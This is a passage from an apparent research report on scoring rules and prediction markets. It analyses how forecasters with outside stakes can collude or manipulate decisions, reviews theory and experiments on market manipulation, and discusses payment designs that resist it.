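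Neyman and Roughgarden call such a plan expected arbitrage. Every member expects it to raise the group's total, although it may not do so under every outcome. Neyman proves that the members can always divide the total so that each expects to benefit. Each member receives what its honest report would have earned, plus an equal share of the group's gain or loss. He left open whether any strictly proper scheme prevents expected arbitrage.

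Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, claims to have found two scoring mechanisms that prevent gains from collusion, both of which use chance. In one, the client collects the forecasts, pairs the forecasters at random, and gives each its own score minus its partner's. In the other, the client arranges the forecasters in a random ring and subtracts from each one's score the score of the forecaster before it. The proof for pairs shows that two forecasters cannot gain by colluding once they have been drawn against each other, but it does not cover coalitions that form before the draw. Suppose two of four forecasters believe 0.4 and 0.6 and agree in advance to report 0.5, under a quadratic score scaled by k. If they are drawn against each other, which happens one time in three, they gain nothing. Otherwise they gain 0.02k between them whatever the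 outcome. (This counterexample is new.) Averaged over all possible draws, a forecaster's payment equals the ordinary zero-sum score, so a coalition that agrees on its reports before the draw keeps its average advantage. Edwards's claim therefore looks too strong for panels of four or more.

A client who also acts on the forecasts has another reason to be careful with these schemes, because most of them bring back the original motive to manipulate the decision. For example, consider Neyman and Roughgarden's payments with three forecasters and α just below zero, where action A succeeds with probability 0.9, action B succeeds with probability 0.5, and the client uses the optimistic rule. If all the forecasters are honest, the client takes A and each forecaster expects 0.54. If one forecaster reports slightly more than 0.9 for B, the client takes B and that forecaster expects 1.18. The forecaster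 gains because the scheme penalizes it four times over for its rivals' accuracy, and B's outcome is harder for them to predict.

A large positive α instead makes forecasters prefer predictable outcomes. The two effects cancel only when α equals n(n − 2), where n is the number of forecasters. For three forecasters that value is 3, which Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem does not cover because it requires α to be negative or at least 16. These calculations are new. Freeman and colleagues' payments also make forecasters prefer predictable outcomes. The zero-sum score itself solves both problems only when there are two forecasters.

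### What it costs a coalition to buy a decision

A coalition that wants a particular decision does not need its members to disagree. The calculations from here on are new unless a source is cited. They use the earlier example, in which all predictors know that A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.2, under the Brier score and the optimistic rule.

Suppose m of the n predictors want B, and the others report honestly. Only one member has to lie. It overstates B by d = 0.3, the decision maker takes B, and the liar loses k·d². Under zero-sum scoring, its n − 1 rivals share that amount equally. The m − 1 rivals inside the coalition can hand their shares back, so the coalition as a whole loses only

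k·d² × (n − m)/(n − 1).

The same fraction limits arbitrage, but here it helps the coalition. Subtracting the members' scores from each other shrinks the coalition's gain when it tries to raise its score, but also shrinks its loss when it gives up score to get the decision it wants.

The table gives the result for a panel of ten. The last column extends the earlier supplier example, where the coalition's members together gain $1 million from their preferred action and the decision maker wants to lose no more than 5 percentage points.

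| Members of the coalition | Joint loss from getting B | Value of B needed per member | Stakes the supplier example needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09k | 0.09k | $400 million |
| 2 | 0.08k | 0.04k | $450 million |
| 5 | 0.05k | 0.01k | $720 million |
| 9 | 0.01k | 0.0011k | $3.6 billion |
| 10 | 0 | any positive amount | no amount is enough |

If every predictor joins, the coalition loses nothing by colluding, because its members' scores add up to zero whatever they report. Any positive joint value then makes the deal worthwhile, even one dollar against stakes of a billion, provided that the deal is binding. Members who want B can compensate those who don't, as long as the supporters gain more than the opponents lose.

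A coalition of all the predictors doesn't have to overstate B either. Its members can all report the true 0.2 for B and slightly less for A, as two predictors with a strong enough shared preference might do without any agreement. Every score is then zero, so nobody has winnings to return, and the decision maker sees a unanimous panel with an accurate record. With a deal, predictors with little or no interest in B will also take part if somebody pays them.

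Scoring each predictor separately for accuracy would partly protect against such a coalition. Suppose ten predictors want the decision maker to be overconfident about A, perhaps so that it builds a larger factory. They all report 0.9 instead of 0.5. Under zero-sum scoring, their errors are equal, so the lie doesn't lower anyone's score. Under separate scoring, each would lose 0.4² × k = 0.16k, and the group would lose 1.6k.

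But separate scoring penalises only lies about the action taken. If the whole panel understates A's chance of success to get B, A is never taken, so the lie is never tested, and each member's expected score rises by 0.09k because B is easier to predict. If the panel instead steered the decision from an action that succeeds with probability 0.8 to one that succeeds with probability 0.5, which is harder to predict, each member's expected score would fall by 0.09k. Separate scoring can therefore deter or encourage a full coalition, depending on which action is more predictable, while zero-sum scoring does neither.

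Deals also remove the limits on distorting a self-fulfilling forecast. In the earlier linear example, the fixed point was 0.6, and a publisher that valued the event at 0.1 with stakes of 1 raised the event's true probability by only 5 points. It stopped there because its rivals gained from its error. If the rivals agree to return those gains, the publisher can announce a probability of 1, which raises the true probability to 0.8 without lowering the predictors' combined score.

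### One predictor outside the deal

A single outsider that cares only about its score hinders collusion, but less so on a large panel. If nine of ten predictors collude, they cannot get B chosen by understating A, because the outsider's honest forecast for A would again determine the choice, and the outsider would win at least 0.09k from them.

The coalition can instead have one member overstate B. The outsider then doesn't correct the false report because it gains from it, by 0.01k in this example, just as an honest rival gains from a lone manipulator's false report and leaves it uncorrected.

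One outsider thus raises the coalition's loss from zero to k·d²/(n − 1), which is 0.09k on a panel of two, 0.045k on a panel of three and 0.01k on a panel of ten. In the earlier volunteer's dilemma, two predictors on a panel of three wanted B, and each hoped the other would lie and lose 0.09k. They can resolve this with a deal in which the one that doesn't lie passes on the 0.045k it gains and the two split the remaining loss equally. Each then needs to value B at only slightly more than 0.0225k.

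Recruiting members can be difficult because outsiders profit from collusion without joining it. Suppose one predictor on a panel of ten values B at 0.05k and the other nine care only about money. It would lose 0.09k by lying alone, so it needs help. With five recruits, the coalition of six loses 0.04k, which leaves 0.01k of the value of B to divide among them. Each of the four outsiders gains 0.01k. Even a coalition of all ten would have just 0.05k to share, or 0.005k each on average. Each of the other nine would rather let others join, so the coalition may never form.

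A panel of two lacks this protection. The interested predictor will not lie alone, so its only rival earns nothing unless they make a deal. Any payment leaves the rival better off, and the two can divide the full 0.05k. A large panel therefore makes collusion harder to organise but reduces the loss to a coalition that has already formed.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Each member of a deal like this has an incentive to break it. Suppose the whole panel has agreed to report 0.2 for B and just under 0.2 for A. A member that instead tells the truth about A gains k·d² = 0.09k, as with two predictors that both want B, and the gain is the same however many predictors there are. Edwards makes a similar point about forecasters who share a belief and all agree to report something else. Under his rules they lose nothing by lying together, but each would gain by breaking the agreement.

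A member that breaks the deal gains 0.09k but loses the value it places on B. If every member values B at 0.09k or more, no member gains by breaking the deal. Otherwise the members need some way to bind each other, and a deposit would be enough. If each member values B at v = 0.01k, defecting yields a net gain of 0.08k, so a member will keep the deal if breaking it forfeits a deposit of more than 0.08k. Whoever holds the deposits has to be able to see the reports, or at least which action the decision maker takes.

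Repeated dealings can replace a deposit. Suppose the same predictors face the same kind of decision again and again, and they all return to honest reporting for good once anybody defects. That threat is credible because honest reporting is an equilibrium. A member that keeps the deal receives v in every round. If its discount factor, the value now of one unit of reward in the next round, is δ, its total is v/(1 − δ). A defector receives k·d² once and nothing afterwards. The deal therefore holds if

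v/(1 − δ) ≥ k·d².

With v = 0.01k and a temptation of 0.09k, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.89. For predictors that don't mind waiting, δ is the chance of another round, so a δ of 0.89 means that they expect about nine rounds, counting the current one. In general, the expected number of rounds must be at least k·d²/v, the temptation divided by the deal's value per round.

How patient the predictors must be depends slightly on the form of the deal. If the first predictor overstates B and the second promises to return its winnings, the second can keep the money after the decision maker has taken B. It then gains 0.09k and still gets the 0.01k that B is worth to it in that round, so the discount factor must be at least 0.90 instead of 0.89.

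Higher stakes still make unenforceable deals harder to sustain, but they no longer set a firm limit on what a coalition can do. Suppose two suppliers each earn $1 million whenever the decision maker takes an action that is 5 percentage points worse than the best one. At stakes of $400 million, a supplier would also gain $1 million by defecting, so the deal holds even in a single round. At $4 billion, the gain from defecting is $10 million, so the deal holds only if the suppliers expect to meet at least ten times. If they expect to meet a hundred times, stakes of $4 billion are far too low to break the deal.

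Predictors that want different things can also collude by taking turns. Suppose one cares about decisions in odd rounds and the other about decisions in even rounds, and each values its preferred action at 0.02k. In each round, one predictor helps the other and gets nothing for it, though it could gain 0.09k by telling the truth. The helper keeps the deal if its discount factor is at least about 0.90, almost the same threshold as when both gain 0.01k in every round. A decision maker therefore can't rule out collusion by checking that no two predictors ever want the same action.

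Such deals are much harder to sustain if everyone knows which round is the last. Members that value B at 0.01k have nothing to lose by defecting in that round, so the deal fails there. They then have no reason to keep it in the round before, and by the same reasoning it fails from the start. This argument assumes that each predictor acts only on its own future rewards. Copies of one model might instead make matching choices without any promise, because they reason in the same way.

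Repetition cannot support a deal among all the predictors if they care only about their scores and know the same facts. As in the proof of Hudson's theorem, honesty guarantees each of them at least zero, so any agreement that gives one predictor more than zero gives another less than honesty would. In the formula, v is zero, so the left-hand side is zero for every discount factor below 1, and a defector gains 0.09k without giving anything up.

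When forecasters with different beliefs form a coalition that leaves somebody out, each round of arbitrage takes more money from the outsiders. A member that broke the agreement would lose its share of future gains, so score alone can hold the deal together.

### When collusion helps the decision maker

Coalitions that care only about score can even make forecasts more honest. In the earlier example of seven predictors under the averaging rule, all seven gave A a chance of 0 and B its true chance of 0.2, and no single predictor could move the averages enough to get A chosen. Two predictors can, by both reporting slightly more than 0.5 for A and 0 for B. The average for A is then just above 1/7 and the average for B is exactly 1/7, so the decision maker takes A. The other five are wrong about A by 0.5, and each of the two gains about 0.21k.

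Hudson proves a general result of this kind for strong equilibria, which are sets of reports that no group of predictors can change so that at least one member scores higher and none scores lower. Under zero-sum scoring and the averaging rule, every strong equilibrium leads the decision maker to the truly best action, and every predictor tells the truth about that action. The result holds for any number of predictors, provided the decision maker's preferences satisfy independence. The idea of the proof is that if one predictor's lie leads to a worse action, the others together can outweigh that predictor and gain from its error.

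Hudson's definition is based on each member's own score and excludes side payments. A short calculation suggests that honest reporting would survive such payments as long as the predictors share the same beliefs. When the outsiders are honest, a coalition of m of the n predictors has a total score of −k(n − m)/(n − 1) times the sum of its members' squared errors. This is never above zero, so the coalition has no profit to divide.

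The result reverses when predictors care about the outcome. Suppose nine of ten predictors want B, and the decision maker averages the forecasts. The nine report 0 for A and the true 0.2 for B. If the tenth honestly reports 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, the averages are 0.05 and 0.2. The decision maker therefore takes B, and the false forecasts for A are never scored. Under the optimistic rule, the same coalition would have had to overstate B and lose 0.01k. Under averaging it loses nothing, and the tenth predictor cannot stop it. Even if the tenth reported 1 for A and 0 for B, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.18, and the decision maker would still take B.

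## Forecasters with a stake in the decision: theory and evidence from prediction markets

Only the members of a closed panel of predictors can correct a false forecast, and they may prefer to let it stand. In a prediction market, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a probability, anyone who thinks the forecast is wrong can trade against it. But markets also attract people with a stake in the result. Chen and colleagues give the example of a market that GE Energy ran in 2005 and 2006. Employees traded on new technology ideas, and the ideas with the highest average price over the last five days received research funding, so anyone who had proposed an idea could gain by bidding up its price.

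### How a market scoring rule works

The economist Robin Hanson devised a simple way to run such a market, called a market scoring rule. The organiser posts a starting probability. Traders then arrive one at a time, and each may replace the current probability p with a new one, p′. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives

score of p′ − score of p.

Each trader thus earns the amount by which she improves the previous forecast's score, or loses the amount by which she worsens it. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 0.34 if the event happens and loses 0.51 if it does not. If she believes the probability is 0.7, she expects to gain 0.08, more than she would expect from any other report. Organisers can present the same rule as a market in shares that pay a dollar if the event happens, with a program that sets the price.

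In the sum of the payments, every forecast except the first and the last cancels out, so the organiser pays only for the improvement of the final forecast over the starting one. With logarithmic scores, stakes of k and a starting forecast of 0.5, the organiser pays at most 0.69k, however many people trade.

The subtraction resembles zero-sum scoring, but it compares a trader with the previous forecast instead of with rivals who report at the same time. Under the Brier rule, a trader who replaces p_0 with p when the truth is q expects

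k·(p_0 − q)² − k·(p − q)².

As in Hudson's score, the uncertainty of the event cancels out but the error of the previous forecast remains, so a trader who influences the decision can steer it to the action where that error is largest. In the earlier example, actions A and B have true chances of 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose each has its own market, which opens at 0.5 and pays out only if the decision maker takes that action. A trader who knows the truth earns nothing if the decision maker takes A, but she earns 0.09k if she understates A and reports B honestly, so that the decision maker takes B. (This calculation is new.) The rule is safer when the outcome becomes known whatever the decision maker does, as with a flu season.

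### An interested trader whose stake is known

Chen and colleagues study a market of this safer kind with two traders, Alice and Bob, who each have private information about the event. Alice trades once, then Bob trades once, and the market closes. Both care about their market earnings, but Alice, like the drug company in the flu example, also receives an outside payment that rises with the final price. Bob knows about this payment. The market uses a logarithmic score with stakes of 1.

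In one of their numerical examples, the outside payment equals the final price. Alice has good news (news that makes the event more likely) with probability 0.9, and Bob has good news with probability 0.6, independently of Alice. The probability of the event depends on both:

| | Bob has good news | Bob has bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has good news | 1 | 0.1 |
| Alice has bad news | 0.9 | 0 |

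Before she knows Bob's news, Alice's estimate is 0.64 if her news is good and 0.54 if it is bad. Suppose Bob takes her report at face value. If her news is bad, reporting 0.64 instead of 0.54 lowers her expected score by 0.021 but raises the final price by 0.1 whatever Bob's news is, so she lies. Bob can work this out, so he cannot trust a report of 0.64, and honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

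Alice can win back his trust by exaggerating her good news. If her news is bad, she would report at most 0.747 to pass it off as good, because her expected loss in score then equals 0.1, the most she could gain. If her news is good, she would go as high as 0.827, because the same exaggerated report is closer to her true estimate and lowers her expected score less. In the equilibrium that Chen and colleagues consider most natural, she reports 0.747 with good news and her true estimate of 0.54 with bad news. Bob can then tell which news she has, and he sets the correct final price.

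To state the general condition, let L(q, r) be the expected score that Alice loses by reporting r when her own estimate is q:

L(q, r) = q·ln(q/r) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

Let Y_good be the report above her estimate at which this loss equals everything she could gain outside the market by convincing Bob that her news is good, given that it really is good. Let Y_bad be the corresponding report when her news is bad. Chen and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which Bob always learns her news exists if and only if

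Y_good ≥ Y_bad.

They compare this to Michael Spence's theory of education, in which able workers earn degrees that would take less able workers too much effort. The degree shows ability even if it teaches nothing. Similarly, Alice's exaggeration is useless as a forecast, but it shows that her news is good.

The condition always holds when Alice's news and Bob's are independent. It can fail when a trader with bad news has more to gain from being believed. Suppose the event is certain if both traders have good news and very unlikely otherwise, and that good news for one usually means bad news for the other. With one parameter of Chen and colleagues' counterexample set to 0.01, an Alice with bad news is 98% sure that Bob has good news. If she can convince him that hers is good too, the final price jumps from 0.02 to 1. She would report as much as 0.66 for this. An Alice with good news expects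 Bob's news to be bad, has little to gain, and would report at most 0.12. She cannot afford a report that a liar would not imitate. (The figures 0.66 and 0.12 are new.)

Whether full revelation is possible also depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss from exaggerating grows without limit as the report approaches 1, so an Alice with good news can always find a report that an Alice with bad news would not copy. The Brier rule caps this loss. In the main example, an Alice with bad news who reports 1 loses (1 − 0.54)² × k = 0.21k. If convincing Bob is worth more to her than that, she gains from any exaggeration that convinces him, and by Chen and colleagues' general theorem full revelation is impossible.

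### Equilibria in which the news stays hidden

Even when full revelation is possible, it may not happen. Chen and colleagues also find pooling equilibria, in which Alice sometimes makes the same report with good and bad news. In one such equilibrium in their example, she reports 0.64 every time. Bob then learns nothing from her, and sets the price at 0.99 if his own news is good and 0.09 if it is bad. When Alice's news is bad, the final price is 9 percentage points too high.

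Chen and colleagues give several reasons to expect the revealing equilibrium. It satisfies the requirement that Bob never attribute to Alice a report that could not benefit her, and it gives her more than many of the pooling equilibria do. But in their example, Alice does better by reporting 0.64 whichever news she has. Her outside payment minus her loss in score then averages 0.63 with good news and 0.61 with bad news, compared with 0.61 and 0.54 in the revealing equilibrium. This pooling equilibrium also satisfies the requirement on Bob's beliefs. These comparisons are new. If Alice can influence which equilibrium is played, she has good reason to prefer the uninformative one.

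Her stake doesn't benefit her on average in either case. The event has an overall probability of 0.63, and as long as Bob interprets her reports correctly, the final price averages 0.63 too. In the revealing equilibrium, she loses 0.028 in expected score each time she has good news, and Bob gains that amount. She would be better off if she could prove she had no stake. This changes if her outside payment rises faster and faster with the price, as it might for a manufacturer whose costs fall with volume. She then benefits when prices vary more, and the two traders' combined earnings are highest when Bob learns everything.

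### When nobody knows whether the stake exists

So far Bob has known about Alice's outside payment. In an earlier version of their paper, Chen and colleagues consider the case where she has one only with some probability. Alice can then be one of four types, because her news may be good or bad and she may or may not have a stake. Without a stake, she reports her estimate, which is 0.64 when her news is good. With a stake and bad news, she can also report 0.64, and Bob cannot tell which type reported it. They prove that full revelation is then impossible whenever the stake is large enough to make this imitation worthwhile, however unlikely she is to have one.

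If Alice rarely has a stake, her lies do little damage on average, but each lie is more effective. When she has a stake only 1% of the time, Bob has almost no reason to doubt a report of 0.64. An Alice with a stake and bad news can then raise the final price by nearly the full 0.1, while losing 0.021 in score (a new figure). Exaggerating no longer restores trust either, because an Alice without a stake has no reason to exaggerate, and Bob has to allow for the possibility that her plain report of 0.64 is a lie. A decision maker can therefore deal more easily with a forecaster who has a declared interest than with one who might have an interest.

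A stake can also come from the scoring itself. Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami studied two markets on related events, in which Alice trades in one market and then follows Bob into the other. As Chen and colleagues explain, she can mislead Bob in the first market and profit later by correcting his mistake. Suppose both markets concern the same event, which has an even chance of happening, and Bob copies Alice's forecast. Both markets use the Brier rule, with stakes of 1 in the first and 3 in the second. Alice reports 0.7 in the first market and loses 0.2² = 0.04 on average. Bob copies 0.7 into the second, and Alice earns an average of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 by moving it back to 0.5. If she had reported 0.5 at the start, Bob would have copied that, and she would have earned nothing in the second market.

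Predictors that answer a series of questions can be in the same position. Under zero-sum scoring, a predictor gains from its rival's later errors, so a predictor that cares only about its total score may want to mislead its rival early on. Hudson's assumption of shared beliefs rules this out, because a predictor can't mislead a rival that already knows the truth.

### A manipulator who ignores profit

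Chen and colleagues' Alice stops lying once the lie would lower her score too much. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, study a manipulator who wants the final price as high as possible, however much they lose by it. Their example is an assistant professor facing a tenure decision, with a market on how often other researchers will cite the professor's paper. Raising the market's stakes has no effect on this manipulator, and only the scepticism of other traders limits the damage.

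In Huang and Shoham's model, a manipulator with no news of her own trades before an honest trader, who puts some probability on her being a manipulator. If he is certain that she is one, he ignores her. If he suspects nothing, she imitates a trader with the best possible news and he believes her. If he is unsure, always claiming the best news may fail, because such news is rare and claiming it makes him more suspicious. Huang and Shoham prove that in equilibrium she chooses at random which of the best few kinds of news to claim.

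An example with new numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose the event has an even chance before any news arrives. An honest first trader has excellent news 1% of the time, which justifies a forecast of 0.9, and good news 30% of the time, which justifies 0.7. The second trader has no news and thinks there is a 10% chance that the first is a manipulator. If manipulators always reported 0.9, the second trader would respond to that report with a final price of only 0.53. In equilibrium, a manipulator reports 0.9 about 15% of the time and 0.7 otherwise, and the second trader sets a price of 0.65 after either report. After a report of 0.9, the second trader would have set 0.9 if he had suspected nothing, and 0.5 if he had known the first trader was a manipulator. Honest traders also lose influence, since one with excellent news now moves the final price to 0.65 instead of 0.9.

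For the case where nobody suspects a manipulator, Huang and Shoham propose several rounds of trading with a limit on how far a trader can move the price in one turn. A trader who moves the price by less than the limit has reached the forecast they believe in, and so revealed their news. A manipulator who imitates extreme news keeps pushing the price for longer than honest traders do. The organiser can therefore stop the market once all traders but one have revealed their news, and use the price at that moment.

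They simulated this with two to four traders, 100 possible pieces of news for each, and limits from 1 to 50 percentage points. With small limits, stopping early sometimes left the price only a tenth as far from the correct value as it would eventually have been. In most two-trader markets, the manipulator finished last more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% without limits. The method helped less when honest traders also tended to have very good news, and a limit that was too small could make the forecast worse. A more serious weakness is that the simulated manipulator always acts as if it had the best possible news. A manipulator who knew about the stopping rule could imitate more moderate news, finish early, and leave an honest trader to finish last.

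### Evidence from the laboratory

In theory, then, traders with a stake in the decision can distort a price, especially when others don't know who they are. An experiment by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter found no such distortion. Participants traded an asset after receiving different private information about its value. In one version, half of them also received a bonus that rose with the median trading price, so they wanted high prices whatever their information. Everyone knew that such traders existed but not who they were. The traders with the bonus tried to raise prices, but the others sold to them at lower prices, and the final accuracy did not suffer.

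Chen and colleagues point out that the bonus depended on prices throughout the trading period, whereas their Alice cares only about the last one. Another difference that seems at least as important is that half of the participants had the same bias and the rest knew it. The rest could therefore discount any high bid without identifying the bidder, much as Huang and Shoham's honest trader discounts a suspicious report. This experiment did not test the harder case of a single hidden manipulator in a group that expects none.

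Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model a market in which a manipulator wants the price to be close to a target. Other traders know the target's distribution but not its exact value. The average target doesn't affect prices, because traders allow for it. A less predictable target can make prices more accurate on average, because the manipulator's trades are mistakes from which well-informed traders profit, and the larger profits give more people a reason to become informed.

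Huang and Shoham object that these traders know the mean and variance of the manipulator's target, so they unsurprisingly cancel its average effect. They add that the result concerns average accuracy and does not apply to market scoring rules. The argument also depends on traders being able to gather more information. A predictor that already knows everything it can know will collect the manipulator's losses without becoming more accurate.

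Other laboratory work is less reassuring. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presents evidence against the view that markets are robust to manipulation. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which managers made decisions using prices from a market that manipulators might have entered. When manipulators were present, the managers made too little use of the information in the prices. They also made worse decisions when they suspected manipulation and there was none. A hidden stake can therefore do harm even if no one acts on it, because the decision maker discounts honest forecasts too.

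### Bets on horses and elections

Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf examined attempts to manipulate American election betting in the early twentieth century, when politicians would bet on themselves to make their chances look better. Before the Berlin state election of 1999, a party emailed its members to encourage them to buy its contracts in a prediction market, hoping to influence voters. According to Chen and colleagues, this moved the price temporarily. Such cases show that people try to manipulate prices, but they are weaker evidence about whether manipulation works, because nobody knows what the price would have been otherwise.

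Colin Camerer avoided this problem by making the bets himself. At racetracks where the odds depend on how much money people have bet on each horse, he placed large bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes of the bet. Camerer suspected that his bets had no lasting effect because some of the other bettors didn't try to infer anything from them. Rhode and Strumpf also ran a small experiment, placing 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 American presidential election.

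### Random bets in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a far larger experiment. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they placed bets on Manifold, a website where users create markets on anything from wars to film awards. At the time, users traded in a play currency that they could turn into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. They randomly divided 817 markets into three groups, pushing the price up by 5 percentage points in one, pushing it down by 5 points in another and leaving the third alone. This opened a 10-point gap between the first two groups, which other traders closed only slowly.

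| Time after the bet | Remaining gap (percentage points) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

The 60-day figure includes 46 markets that had already settled, where an earlier bet could hardly matter. Without them, the remaining gap was 5.9 points.

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence with a model in which traders are cautious and have limited money. In a simulated market with 11 traders who disagree widely, only about 40% of a push from 0.50 to 0.55 is reversed, even after the market has settled. The price returns further with more traders and with more agreement among them. It returns less if traders revise their beliefs towards the price, and not at all if they adopt the price completely.

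The differences between the real markets fit this account. After one week, other traders had closed these shares of the gap:

| Feature of the market | Markets with more of it | Markets with less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% (yes) | 23% (no) |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Trading volume in the last 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% |

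Most of these differences are only weakly significant. The difference in volume over the last 24 hours is more strongly significant, and the difference in total volume is not significant. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign the features at random, so the features may not have caused the differences. The Metaculus result is still suggestive, because traders who can look up an independent forecast have less need to learn from a price that somebody may have manipulated.

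Rasooly and Rozzi ran a follow-up between December 2024 and February 2025 on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. Their bets moved prices by 4 points and cost $15.72 on average. The results were broadly similar. Other traders reversed part of the effect, but average prices stayed higher in the markets the researchers had pushed up than in those they had pushed down. The researchers could follow all the markets for only six days because Manifold closed this part of its site.

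These results contradict the common claim that traders quickly undo any manipulation. But the sums were tiny. The main experiment excluded every market where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 units, or $2. In a market priced at 50% where the move costs $2, Manifold's pricing rule implies that somebody who knows the original price was right can expect to earn about ten cents by reversing the move. (This figure and the $38 below were calculated for this report.) Few people will study a question to earn ten cents. In terms of the misreport cost k·d², an expected loss of ten cents for a 5-point error corresponds to Brier stakes of about $38, whereas the supplier example required stakes of $400 million.

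The experiment is therefore good evidence that small bets can distort thin markets for weeks. It is weak evidence about markets where correcting a price could earn a lot of money, such as those on Polymarket, where traders exchanged about $7 billion in 2024. Rasooly and Rozzi think the effects of their bets may have lasted because the bets were small enough to leave prices plausible. Much larger bets might have produced prices that fewer people believed.

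### What a closed pair lacks

Alice and Bob's market is a closed pair of scored predictors, so Chen and colleagues' results carry over to some extent. But the results depend on Bob having no stake, knowing Alice's incentives and setting the final forecast. If Alice traded last, nobody could correct her, and she would weigh her outside payment against the misreport cost, as the interested predictor did earlier. A decision maker who applies the optimistic rule also cannot interpret reports as Bob does. If Alice exaggerated her good news by reporting 0.747, Bob would infer that the news was good, but the optimistic rule would treat 0.747 as the forecast. And in Hudson's set-up both predictors know the same facts, so Alice would have no private news to signal.

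The larger difference is that outsiders can enter a market. Under the Brier rule, a newcomer who finds a price wrong by d expects to earn k·d² by correcting it. In the flu market, the corrected price also leads to the right decision, so the newcomer's profitable trade helps the decision maker. In a closed pair, however, the honest rival earns the same amount by leaving an overstated forecast alone.

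Outsiders are especially useful when both predictors want B and understate A, which costs a closed pair nothing. Suppose instead that they trade in open markets, one for each action, and leave A at 0.19 and B at 0.20. A newcomer who knows the truth and has no stake can raise A to 0.5. The decision maker then takes A, the outcome tests the new forecast, and the newcomer expects to earn 0.31² × k, or about 0.10k. The two insiders have to fear anyone who might know better, including people who have not yet arrived. (The calculations here and in the next paragraph are new.)

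But open entry does not stop a trader from overstating B when the markets pay out only for the action taken. Suppose A is priced at its true value of 0.5, and a manipulator has raised B from its true value of 0.2 to 0.6. If a newcomer moves B back to 0.2, the decision maker takes A, all trades on B are cancelled, and the newcomer earns nothing. The newcomer does better by lowering B only to 0.51. The decision maker then still takes B, and the newcomer expects to earn (0.4² − 0.31²) × k, or about 0.06k. Like the honest rival in a closed pair, the newcomer profits from the manipulator's error only if the decision maker takes the wrong action.

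## Scoring designs that allow for outside goals

A closed panel has no newcomers to correct a false forecast, so a decision maker that distrusts its predictors' motives has to change how it scores them or how it chooses an action. The crudest change is to make the scores larger. Other designs use information that zero-sum scoring does not use, such as the size of a predictor's stake or how good the outcome was. As before, the figures for actions A and B (true chances 0.5 and 0.2) are new calculations that use the Brier score and, unless the text states another rule, the optimistic rule.

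### Cancelling a known stake

If the decision maker knows how much a predictor gains from a decision, it can deduct that amount from the predictor's pay. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, depending on the forecast of rain. The weather forecaster is related to the owner of the hall, and so benefits from exaggerating the risk. Under a compensation rule, a forecast p that leads to decision d, followed by outcome x, earns

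payment = score(p, x) − b(d, x),

where b(d, x) is what the decision and outcome are worth to the forecaster. The forecaster already receives b(d, x) from outside, so its total is simply score(p, x). If the score is strictly proper, honesty is the only best report. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting has this form.

The mayor learns whether it rained whichever venue she picks, but in the A/B example the decision maker sees only the outcome of the action taken. A single predictor would therefore still gain 0.09k by steering the decision maker to B, the more predictable action, even with its stake cancelled. Zero-sum scoring removes this incentive, and the decision maker can also cancel the stake by deducting v from the interested predictor's zero-sum reward whenever the decision maker chooses B. The predictor's utility is then k·S_i, and Hudson's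 theorem applies again.

The deduction has to be accurate, because if the decision maker deducts e instead of v, the predictor keeps an interest of v − e in B and steers if that exceeds 0.09k. The largest loss the predictor can cause falls from √(v/k) to √(|v − e|/k), so cancelling 90% of the interest reduces this loss by only about two thirds. In the supplier example, estimating the $1 million interest to within $100,000 lowers the required stakes from $400 million to $40 million.

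In Boutilier's general version, a predictor can gain at most 2δ by misreporting if the decision maker knows each value b(d, x) to within a range of width δ. The factor of 2 arises because the decision maker may underestimate the value of the action the lie brings about and overestimate the value of the one honesty would bring about. If the decision maker uses the same point in every range, such as the lower end, the limit falls to δ. For the Brier rule with two outcomes, his bound on the distance between report and belief then becomes √(δ/k), which is the earlier formula with the stake replaced by the uncertainty about it. He adds that the penalties for error need to be steep only near the forecasts at which the decision changes.

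A predictor that loses money through the deduction may refuse to take part. One of Boutilier's rules instead pays the predictor the difference in value between its favourite decision and the actual one. In the A/B example, the interested predictor receives v when the decision maker takes A and nothing when it takes B, so the supplier receives $1 million if it loses the contract. Each interested predictor needs such a payment, and Boutilier expects the total subsidy to grow in proportion to the number of interested predictors. Predictors also have a reason to overstate their stakes. Preliminary work by Boutilier and Sandholm suggests that a decision maker that always takes the action that looks best cannot in general get honest reports of both the stake and the forecast.

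Often the decision maker knows only a limit on the stakes. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that no finite budget then rules out manipulation, unless the decision ignores the forecasts. In their example, a city spends ℓ times the average forecast probability of an extreme weather event on flood barriers. It has a budget of β to pay n predictors, whose outside interests in each dollar of spending add up to at most γ. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the best payment rule allows a distortion in spending of

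(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n).

A short calculation with the Brier rule shows why. Suppose each predictor can earn up to k, so that β = nk. A predictor with an interest of C per dollar who exaggerates by x gains Cℓx/n and loses kx², so it chooses x = Cℓ/(2kn). The effects on spending add up to at most γℓ²/(2βn). This distortion is inversely proportional to the budget because spending changes gradually with the forecasts. For the choice between A and B, which changes abruptly, the largest loss falls only with the square root of the stakes.

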